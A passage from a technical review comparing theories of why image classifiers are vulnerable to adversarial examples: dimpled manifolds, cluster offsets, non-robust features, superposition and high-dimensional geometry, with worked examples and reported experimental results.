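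Melamed and colleagues tried both remedies on seven points on a line in a plane and on 25 points on a plane in space. Ordinary training put the boundary close to the data in the direction perpendicular to the line or plane. Either remedy moved it much further away, and in some runs it stood almost upright, as in the usual picture of a classifier. So whether the boundary lies flat along the data depends largely on the starting weights, and the labels do not require it to.

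They also trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions, and on MNIST images projected onto 32 principal components. Smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the distance to the boundary for attacks off the subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but made almost no difference for attacks within the subspace. These tests extend the result to a deeper network, but the projection puts the MNIST images exactly in a flat subspace, and real images do not lie in one.

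Engineers commonly train image classifiers with weight decay about as strong as in the example, and the classifiers remain easy to fool. Leftover starting weights are therefore probably not the main cause of their fragility, though Melamed and colleagues did not test this inference. Their theorem assumes directions in which the data do not vary at all, but real images vary a little in nearly every direction. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 principal components capture 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, so the other 2,856 share the remaining 5%. Weights in those directions receive a weak training signal, and training can change them in ways that weight decay won't undo.

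Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, are even less likely to have unused weights. A first-layer filter typically reads a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers, and patches from natural photographs almost certainly vary in all 27 directions.

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* reports similar evidence. The leading principal components contributed very little to adversarial perturbations, as expected if the perturbations leave the manifold. But the middle components individually contributed more than the last ones. If leftover random weights were the cause, the last components should contribute most, because the data vary least along them and the weights there should be most intact.

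### Offsets between clusters

Haldar and colleagues argue that leftover weights are not the main cause of the vulnerability, even in theory. They start from a known result about gradient descent on the logistic loss. Once a network of this kind classifies its training data well enough, its weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches a solution that maximises the margin for a given total weight. At that solution, every hidden unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it has no component outside the subspace that the inputs span. The rest of the vector grows until the leftover part, which does not shrink, is a negligible share of it. On exactly flat data, the vulnerability that Melamed and colleagues describe would therefore disappear at convergence.

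To explain why it persists, Haldar and colleagues model the data differently. Let n again be the ambient dimension, k the intrinsic dimension, and g = n − k the dimension gap. The data form several clusters, each with one label. An input consists of a signal in a k-dimensional subspace, an offset shared by its whole cluster, and a little noise. The offset is a random vector with standard deviation τ in each of the n coordinates, so most of it points outside the signal subspace. Each cluster is then a flat k-dimensional piece, parallel to the others but at a slightly different height.

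The offsets give the outside weights a training signal. At convergence, the outside part of each weight vector is a weighted sum of the clusters' offsets, plus noise, and an attacker can exploit this part. The off-manifold perturbation in the proof points along a signed sum of all the offsets, which adds the offsets of clusters with one label and subtracts those of clusters with the other.

The theorem assumes that training has converged and that the data meet four conditions. The cluster centres have length √k. They are nearly perpendicular to one another. Individual inputs stay close to their centre, with noise of length at most 1. Lastly, the offsets are long enough to stand out from random fluctuations. The network then classifies new inputs from these clusters correctly with high probability, yet every such input has a perturbation outside the signal subspace that flips its label. With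 K clusters, of which the rarer label has a share c, the length of that perturbation is at most of order

k / (cτ√(Kg)) in L2, and k√(2 log 2g) / (cgτ) in L-infinity

Both bounds fall as the gap grows. If the total length of the offsets stays in proportion to the signal (τ² = k/n), the L2 bound is proportional to √(n/g), which never falls below 1. Under this scaling, for a 13-dimensional signal, doubling an image's side from 28 to 56 pixels lowers the L2 bound by less than 1% but nearly halves the L-infinity bound.

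The constants in the fourth condition make it demanding, although Haldar and colleagues call it mild. With two clusters, it requires the outside part of an offset to be longer than about 53. The second condition stops offsets from being much longer than the cluster centres, whose length is √k. Together, the two conditions seem to require an intrinsic dimension k in the thousands at least, whereas Haldar and colleagues estimate 13 to 38 for MNIST. The theorem is therefore best read as describing how vulnerability scales.

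Their simulations test that scaling at more modest sizes. They generated 1,000 points with 100 intrinsic dimensions, embedded them in spaces of increasing dimension, and recorded how strong an attack had to be to cut accuracy to 10%. As the ambient dimension rose, weaker off-manifold attacks were enough, and a smaller share of the unrestricted attack lay along the manifold. When they fixed the ambient dimension at 2,000 and raised the intrinsic dimension, the networks became more robust. Smaller starting weights or weight decay improved robustness only slightly. That small improvement is the most direct evidence that leftover weights are not the whole explanation, because it shows that the offsets in these data remain even without leftover weights.

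The image experiments are harder to interpret. Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST digits (a three-pixel border raises the pixel count from 784 to 1,156) and found that convolutional networks became easier to fool under both L2 and L-infinity attacks. They found the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST under L-infinity attacks. But a grey border is identical in every image, so it adds directions in which the data never vary, as in the setting of Melamed and colleagues, without adding any offset between clusters. The results fit a general link between the dimension gap and fragility, but do not favour offsets over leftover weights as the explanation.

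Haldar and colleagues also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The estimated intrinsic dimension barely changed with resolution, and accuracy was about 99% at every size, but the networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to attack. The attacks had a fixed L-infinity limit, which allows an L2 distance five times greater at 320 pixels than at 64, so some of the added vulnerability comes from the larger change allowed. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) likewise found that the mean squared change per pixel fell about fifteenfold between 64 and 400 pixels on one dataset, but left open whether high dimension, the data or the networks are responsible.

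Offsets could explain why attacks carry over between networks, which leftover weights could not easily do. Leftover weights differ from one random start to the next, and two independent random directions in a 706-dimensional space (nine tenths of MNIST's 784) typically have a cosine of only about 0.04. Offsets are a property of the data, so two networks trained on different samples from the same clusters would learn almost the same harmful direction. Szegedy and colleagues saw this kind of transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

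The drawback is that the harmful direction now has meaning. It is perpendicular to each cluster, but it leads from the height of one class towards the height of the other. Because the height differs between classes, it helps to predict the label, and a network that uses it is using real information.

### Training that stops before convergence

Haldar and colleagues prove their theorem for the end point of training, which gradient descent approaches extremely slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies about the simplest possible case, a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and +1. The best boundary is at 0. Gradient descent converges to it, but for almost every starting point the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t steps. Halving the error therefore means squaring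 the number of steps, so halving the error left after 1,000 steps takes a million steps, and halving it again takes a trillion.

The network is tiny, and there is no proof here for larger ones, though Smorodinsky and colleagues consider a faster rate in larger networks highly improbable. Without weight decay, if the trained weights grow like ln(t), as they do in this example, the leftover weights' share shrinks just as slowly. The starting weights can therefore still matter in a finite run, which limits what one can conclude from the claim that leftover weights vanish.

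Removing surplus dimensions with principal components doesn't make networks robust in practice, although it should if those dimensions cause the fragility. To explain this, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that gradient descent learns too little from features that vary only slightly but carry useful information. Their example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak settles those cases, although it varies much less numerically.

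The largest curvature of the loss limits the step size, and curvature is roughly proportional to a feature's variance. If wing length has 100 times the variance of the beak feature, and the loss is approximated by a quadratic, a step size that corrects the wing weight in one step removes only 1% of the remaining error in the beak weight each step, so halving that error takes 69 steps. Training quickly reaches high accuracy and then slowly improves the position of the boundary. Haldar and colleagues prove versions of this for logistic regression and for a two-layer network without ReLUs. In their experiments, much longer training, or second-order methods that correct for differences in curvature, made ordinary networks considerably more robust. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, reduced the benefit.

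So normal weights can make a network fragile if they are too large, as leftovers are, or if they are too small where the data contain a useful low-variance feature. Weight decay removes the leftovers but could also hold back a weight that needs to grow, which may be another reason it helps so little in practice. It still has some use, since *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) found that robustness improves late in training as the network's function becomes simpler around the data, and that this simplification tends to come earlier with stronger weight decay. That evidence comes mostly from small, fully connected networks.

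### Random networks and curved data

Where the data provide no signal, a trained network remains a random one, so results about random networks describe what training has to undo. In 2021, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that a small step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output in networks of fixed depth and a wide range of widths. The step has the same ‖x‖/√n scale that De Palma and colleagues found for very wide layers, up to a constant that grows with depth. Such a small step is enough because these networks are almost linear over a fairly large region around any input. But a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a power of n computes a nearly constant function, and so has no adversarial examples.

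Proofs for convolutional networks took longer. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial perturbations exist, but its bound on their size was larger than necessary and it gave no way to find them. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) showed that a single gradient step finds a perturbation of order ‖x‖/√n. They prove that, with high probability, the output is at most a constant a, the gradient's norm is at least a constant C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that distance against the gradient therefore lowers the output by at least (2C/3) × (2a/C) = 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. The theorem covers networks of fixed depth with smooth activations, which excludes ReLU.

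None of this shows that trained networks stay nearly linear, and Bartlett and colleagues leave that question open. Even if trained networks do, near-linearity would not explain why Paiton and colleagues found a nearby boundary in 50 perpendicular directions.

The argument about unused directions extends to deeper networks, because the correction to a first-layer unit is still a multiple of the input, whatever layers sit above. Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, use this fact to study how networks forget old tasks. In their analysis, as in the two-layer case, weights on unused directions stay fixed without weight decay and are multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step with it.

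Curvature is a harder obstacle. A circle is one-dimensional, but its points span the whole plane, and the direction perpendicular to it at one point is tangent to it a quarter-turn away. Every weight on the plane therefore receives a training signal from somewhere on the circle. Training leaves the weights unchanged along a direction only if no training input has a component in that direction, and a low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee that such a direction exists. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of which conditions on the surface, the data and the network allow a small perturbation perpendicular to a curved surface to change the answer. The theorem of Anders and colleagues applies to curved surfaces and shows that the network's values on the surface do not determine its slope perpendicular to the surface. The slope that gradient descent produces depends on how much the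 training signal from distant parts of the surface constrains it.

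## The view that networks use real but fragile features

When clusters with different labels lie at slightly different heights, as in the model of Haldar and colleagues, the direction that fools a network also helps it predict labels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary image sets are full of such directions. In their account, photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that correlate with particular classes, and a tiny change to the pixels can reverse these patterns. Training rewards accuracy alone, so a network uses them along with features people recognize, such as ears and tails. The dimpled-manifold model, by contrast, doesn't require an adversarial perturbation to carry any information about the target class.

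### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful if the agreement survives an attacker who picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each input:

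E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive average without an attacker and a negative one with an attacker.

Suppose inputs have two independent coordinates. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, which makes it the better guide to the label. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance:

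score = x₁ + 40x₂

The classifier gets 98.7% of inputs right, compared with 84.1% using the first coordinate alone. At the average input of the positive class, (1, 0.1), the score is 5. The nearest point on the boundary is 0.125 away, almost exactly in the x₂ direction, while the distance to the boundary along x₁ is 5. If an attacker can move inputs by 0.25, the first coordinate's average agreement with the label falls from 0.71 to 0.53, and the second's falls from 0.89 to −1.34.

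For bell-curve data of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues also prove that fragility comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The classifier's measure divides the length of a step by the spread of the data in that direction, while the attacker's limit applies to the length itself. For a given total variance, the classifier is least fragile when the data spread equally in all directions.

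### Training on images with the wrong labels

The main evidence for the theory is an experiment on real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues carried it out on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad groups of animals:

1. Train a network on the original images in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by taking the next class in the list, so that every cat becomes a "deer".
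3. Use PGD to make the network give the target class, moving each CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5.
4. Replace the true label with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images and labels alone, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, with cats labelled as deer and deer labelled as dogs. The new network still learns to recognise cats.

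| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Reduced ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment. They got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the next class as the target, compared with 10% or 11% for guessing.

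The lower figures, from the next-class rule, are the stronger evidence. With random targets, the attack can slightly strengthen recognisable features of the target class, and a network might learn from those faint features because nothing else in the image predicts the new label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) concede this possibility in *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to published comments. The next-class rule prevents it by consistently pairing the recognisable features of one class with the label of the next. A network that relied on those features would label real cats as deer and score close to zero.

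The two-coordinate example shows how learning is still possible. If we move every input by 0.25 along x₂, across the boundary, and swap its label, the inputs now labelled negative centre on (1, −0.15) and those labelled positive on (−1, 0.15). The best classifier for these data is −x₁ + 60x₂. It gives the first coordinate the wrong sign but still gets 94% of the original inputs right, because the second coordinate outweighs the first.

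Now suppose the second coordinate has the same spread but the same average in both classes, and the first classifier gives it a weight of 40 by accident. A shift of only 0.05 still fools that classifier. However, a classifier trained on the relabelled inputs gets 24% of the original inputs right, which is worse than guessing. In this simple setting, a classifier can learn the right answer from a perturbation only if the perturbation changes a feature that predicts the label.

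In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it still generalised to the original test set. He therefore interprets the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues differently, as one case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues reply that errors can carry real information. If a fairly accurate model calls a horse on grass a frog because the picture is green, a new network trained on that error learns that green goes with frogs, which is often true. They add that the new network can't be copying the old one's weights, since the experiment also works when the two have different architectures. Under the next-class rule, the labels depend only on the true class, so anything the new network learns from the old one must come through the perturbations.

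It is less clear what the fragile features look like. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of recognisable features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should be called features at all. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, not just the labels for one task.

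### The dimpled-manifold reading

Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelled-training result without any hidden patterns. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole, with "cat" on the upper side. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and each guacamole up by 2ε, producing a warped copy of the data manifold. When a new network trains on this copy, its boundary first follows the warped surface and then dimples by ε to fit the new labels. The displaced cats are labelled "guacamole", so the boundary must pass above them, which puts it ε below the cats' original positions. By the same argument, it is ε above the original guacamole. The two networks therefore have nearly the same boundary, and the original cats are on the cat side of both.

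The argument doesn't depend on the new network's architecture or random starting weights, because the displaced images record which way the first network's score rises. It does depend heavily on the claim that boundaries stay very close to their training data. Only that claim rules out a boundary that passes above the cats' original positions. Such a boundary would fit the new labels equally well, with a wider margin, but would misclassify every real cat.

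Explaining transfer is harder. The other networks an attacker hopes to fool were trained independently on unaltered images, and those images contain no information about which direction raises the first network's score. Transfer therefore remains an open problem, as Shamir and colleagues acknowledge.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that exploit the peculiarities of a single network. He trained eleven networks of the same design from different random starts and chose one to attack. He then searched for changes that made the attacked network give the target class while the other ten kept giving the true one. These changes fooled the attacked network at least 98.6% of the time. He tested whether they also fooled a freshly trained network, and whether a new network could learn from them under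 the next-class rule.

| Perturbation | Freshly trained network gives the target class | Relabelled training: true class on test images | Relabelled training: next class on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Network-specific, L-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Network-specific, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

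With the network-specific perturbations, the new network learned to call cats deer, as a person would expect from the labels. Even ordinary PGD gave a mixed result under the L-infinity limit, where the new network followed the recognisable content more often than the fragile features. Engstrom and colleagues say that their own networks followed the fragile features more often. The type and size of the attack may explain the difference, since Nakkiran's L2 limit was 2.5, five times theirs.

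These results are also hard to explain with the dimpled-manifold model. Network-specific perturbations move images across the first network's boundary too, so the warped-surface argument seems to predict that a new network would recover that boundary, but it didn't. Shamir and colleagues could answer that Nakkiran's search was also constrained by ten other networks, so the images may not have moved by the shortest route, and the displaced images may not form a smooth surface. But that answer relies on a condition on the perturbations that the warped-surface argument does not state.

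Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argues has no fragile features under any reasonable definition. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. An 18-layer network trained to fit 99.9% of the labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

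He also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For every robust feature there is another function that agrees with it on all the data and is fragile elsewhere, so by this definition every dataset has non-robust features. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the score sin(πx) + 20z counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though z is zero for every real input and carries no information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition admits features that combine a robust signal with a useless fragile one. They argue that the experiment rules these out as an explanation, because an attack would reverse only the useless part and a new network would then learn the wrong labels.

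Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant that all adversarial examples are features. Some are bugs, meaning they exploit a flaw in one trained network, and overfitting is a known cause. They claim that fixing the bugs won't remove the problem while useful but fragile features remain. Nakkiran's results are compatible with that claim, and he concludes that both kinds of adversarial example exist.

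How common each kind is depends on the size of the perturbation. Crawford and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network and measured how much each successful perturbation changed the average output of four others with the same design but different random starts. They scaled the measure so that 1 is the typical difference between clean images of the two classes, and they treat a score below 0.10 as a sign of a bug. The share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10 was 64% at an L-infinity limit of 1/255, 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The last figure may understate how common bugs are, because a search with a large limit can cross the boundary through a bug and then change shared features too.

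The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly. The share of bugs at 1/255 fell from 64% to 28%, but the average L2 change needed to alter shared features stayed at 0.38. However, this measure counts anything that retrained networks have in common as a feature. If the networks shared a steep slope in a direction unrelated to the label, perturbations along it would also count.

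### Why attacks carry over between networks

If the data contain useful fragile patterns, independently trained networks should learn many of the same ones, and a change that reverses them should fool all these networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested a consequence of this by training five architectures on the next-class training set, which they had made with a 50-layer network. The architectures that then classified ordinary test images most accurately were also the ones most often fooled by the 50-layer network's adversarial examples when trained normally instead. Engstrom and colleagues report that Nakkiran's perturbations, which neither transfer to other networks nor help a network trained on them classify ordinary images, fit the same trend.

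Five architectures is a small sample, and one that resembles the original network could do well on both measures for reasons unrelated to the data. Nakkiran's table is better evidence because he kept the architecture the same and changed the perturbations. The perturbations that didn't transfer to other networks also didn't work as training data.

*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) reports that perturbations transfer better between networks when they are kept closer to the manifold of natural images. Liu, Guo and Gao tested 12 target networks, both convolutional networks and transformers, and found improvements for ten existing attacks in 28 configurations. They suggest that different networks' boundaries partly line up near the manifold and diverge farther from it.

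This is a problem for the idea that the shape of the manifold gives all networks similar slopes perpendicular to it, because the off-manifold part of a perturbation should then transfer well. But the evidence is indirect. Liu and colleagues often approximate the manifold with simple image operations, such as resizing or reducing the number of brightness levels, which remove fine detail whether or not it lies off the manifold. Their method also changes the starting point of the attack, so not all of the gain comes from staying near the manifold.

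### Features that share directions inside a network

Another explanation attributes the fragility to how networks store features. A layer with 20 units has only 20 perpendicular directions. If it represents 100 features, their directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Researchers call this superposition. It does little harm on ordinary inputs as long as few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable when they packed in more features, but drew no firm conclusion about how much this matters in practice.

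If the 100 features have directions of length 1, spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one direction with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. The direction's overlap with itself accounts for 1, leaving 4 for the other 99. An attacker who changes only those other features, by a total length of 0.1, can therefore shift the network's reading of the untouched feature by up to √4 × 0.1 = 0.2. With 100 dimensions, the directions could all be perpendicular, and the shift would then be zero.

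Gorton and Lewis (2025) used these dimensions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They varied how often features were active in the training data, since rarer features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

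For ImageNet classifiers, the evidence is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of non-robust ones, which suggests that robust networks have less superposition. PGD, a multi-step attack, raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, although a one-step attack raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changes.

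Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input listed several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct answer was the class with the largest total. They could therefore check exactly whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer or only the network's answer. A linear network had to pass the classes through a narrow layer. Attacks succeeded when this layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, but 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples when the two numbers were equal.

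The attacks matched the direction that the theory predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker support than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted direction is just the gradient of the margin, which a gradient attack would follow closely anyway. The results on transfer are more informative. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged seven classes differently in a two-dimensional layer, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When pairs of inputs tended to occur together, 33% transferred. With a stronger pattern of correlations that fixed the order of all seven classes, the networks converged on almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

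So superposition can explain transfer as long as the data make different networks overlap their features in the same way. The perturbation doesn't have to contain a hidden pattern of the target class. Stevinson and colleagues add that such perturbations would generally lie off the manifold, because they activate features in combinations that natural images never produce.

Stevinson and colleagues measured how closely the overlaps between class directions in an image classifier's final layer correlated with each attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. With CIFAR-10's ten classes squeezed into two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but accuracy was only 59%. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16 and accuracy rose to 89%. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 as the activity shrank from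 29 effective dimensions to 6. These correlations describe the pattern of an attack and don't measure how small a successful perturbation can be. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

It is also unclear how superposition would produce the relabelled-training result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they did not test this.

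### Where the predictions differ

Shamir and colleagues call the feature view complementary to theirs and associate non-robust features with off-manifold directions. The two views still differ on how much those directions reveal about the label. Ignoring the fragile coordinate lowers accuracy by 14.6 percentage points in the example with the score x₁ + 40x₂, while ignoring z in sin(πx) + 20z does not lower it at all. If one could remove the fragile directions from every image and retrain, the feature view predicts a loss of accuracy, but the dimpled-manifold model does not.

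Deciding which directions to remove is difficult. The coordinate x₂ varies so little that a low-dimensional approximate manifold would leave it out. A perturbation along x₂ would then count as off-manifold even though x₂ is informative. A perturbation nearly perpendicular to the estimated manifold is therefore compatible with both views.

The feature view and the dimpled-manifold model also differ on what happens when only the training data change. To keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, Ilyas and colleagues altered unrelated images until the network's last hidden layer responded to them almost as it did to the original training images. A network trained normally on the altered images reached 85.4% accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set and 48.2% under L2 attacks of size 0.25, compared with 4.5% under the same attacks for a network trained on the original images.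 The feature view predicts this improvement. The dimpled-manifold model does not obviously explain it, unless the altered images spread into more dimensions.

The improvement largely disappears under stronger attacks. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, the network trained on altered images kept 42.2% accuracy under L-infinity attacks of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for an adversarially trained network. Most successful attacks at 8/255 changed features shared with other networks, so fragile features had apparently returned. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset cannot force a network to use robust features, because the same images can support several ways of recognising a class.

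Neither view covers Nakkiran's black and white images. The noise varies independently in every pixel, so the data have no low-dimensional surface for a perturbation to leave, and no fragile pattern predicts the label. The network still became fragile because its decision boundary bent around individual mislabeled images.

The feature view predicts that adversarial training makes a network rely on different patterns and give up some useful information. Shamir and colleagues predict that the boundary stays nearly the same but its dimples deepen, and they attribute any lost accuracy to the difficulty of bending the boundary so sharply. If they are right, a network flexible enough to make those bends could be robust without losing accuracy.

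## Explanations from high-dimensional geometry

Neither the dimpled-manifold model nor the feature view explains Nakkiran's black and white images, which, like photographs, have many pixels. Several accounts propose high dimension as the cause of fragility, but they differ on whether the dimension that matters is that of the input space, the data, or the regions that a network assigns to each class.

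### Many small changes add up

The oldest of these accounts comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. It starts from a linear classifier, whose score is w·x, a weighted sum of the n input values. An attacker moves every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average size m, the score changes by

ε × m × n

The largest change to any single value is still ε, but the effect on the score grows with n. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each value changes by 8/255, each change shifts the score by about 0.0003 on average. Together, the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image shift it by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96. The 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph shift it by about 47.

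Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are fragile for the same reason, since engineers build them from nearly linear units to make them easy to train. When the researchers moved an image of a digit steadily further along the attack direction, the class scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions rather than scattered pockets.

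This also suggests why attacks transfer between models. If only the direction matters, and classifiers trained on the same task learn similar weights, one perturbation should fool many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues took examples that fooled a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models misclassified an example, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a stored prototype, the figure was 54.3%.

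Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, find the argument unconvincing because the score w·x is itself a sum of n terms. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as the image grows, the score grows in proportion to the attacker's change to it. They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which multiplies the number of pixels by 51, and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel for both.

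Both arguments can be right, depending on how well the weights match the images. If the weights resemble the difference between the classes, the terms of w·x mostly have the same sign and their sum grows like n. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the terms partly cancel and the score grows only like √n, while the change an attacker can make to the score still grows like n. This second case describes the untrained networks that De Palma and colleagues studied, so the linear account explains the fragility of random networks well. How well it explains trained networks depends on how much of their weights is unrelated to the data.

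Tanay and Griffin also built a high-dimensional problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. Changing a black-class image along the classifier's gradient turns its right half grey and then white, at which point a person would change their answer too.

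### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that adversarial examples exist when the class boundary lies close to the surface that holds the data. They published it five years before the dimpled-manifold model and worked it out for flat boundaries. They compare a linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. The strength of the linear classifier's adversarial examples depends only on the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors. This angle can approach 90 degrees with almost no loss of accuracy if the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary.

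Suppose two classes are centred at +1 and −1 along x₁, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that x₂ averages zero in both classes with a standard deviation of 0.01. The centroid classifier uses only x₁. It classifies 99.96% of inputs correctly, and its boundary is 1 away from each class centre. A classifier that uses the score x₁ + 20x₂ is right 99.7% of the time, but its weight vector is at 87 degrees to the centroid classifier's, and its boundary is only 0.05 from each class centre. Here x₂ carries no information about the class, whereas the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues do.

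Tanay and Griffin argue that training produces the worse classifier because of overfitting. With a finite training set, tilting the boundary along a low-variance direction can correct errors on a few training images. In their experiments, strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) brought the classifier close to the nearest-centroid one, while weak regularisation produced strong adversarial examples. They conclude that the right amount of regularisation avoids the strongest adversarial examples.

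That conclusion doesn't carry over easily to deep networks, which stay fragile under the usual amount of weight decay. The linear classifiers were also only mildly vulnerable to begin with, since fooling them takes a clearly visible change that looks roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later applied the idea to deep networks, conjecturing that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

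### More directions in which to leave the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a key source of fragility is codimension, the difference d − k between the dimension d of the input space and the dimension k of the data surface. To be robust at distance ε, a classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of the surface. This region forms a tube around the surface and has dimension d, however small k is.

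Training examples cover very little of the tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell bound the share of its volume that lies within ε of any of N training points. For a two-dimensional surface of area A, the share is at most

2πε²N / (dA)

and for a k-dimensional surface it falls roughly as (d − k)^(−k/2). One of their test problems has two parallel squares, each 20 units wide, with a gap of 2 between them. A grid of 450 points is dense enough to put every point of the squares within 1 of a training example. In 500 dimensions, the formula says that the balls of radius 1 around those examples fill at most 0.7% of the tubes of the same radius. A network could be right throughout all the balls, and so on the whole of both squares, and still be wrong almost everywhere else in the tubes.

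Their experiments with circles show how codimension affects ordinary training. They trained networks on two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, using 1,000 points from each, and added coordinates that were always zero. As the number of added coordinates rose, the networks became steadily easier to fool.

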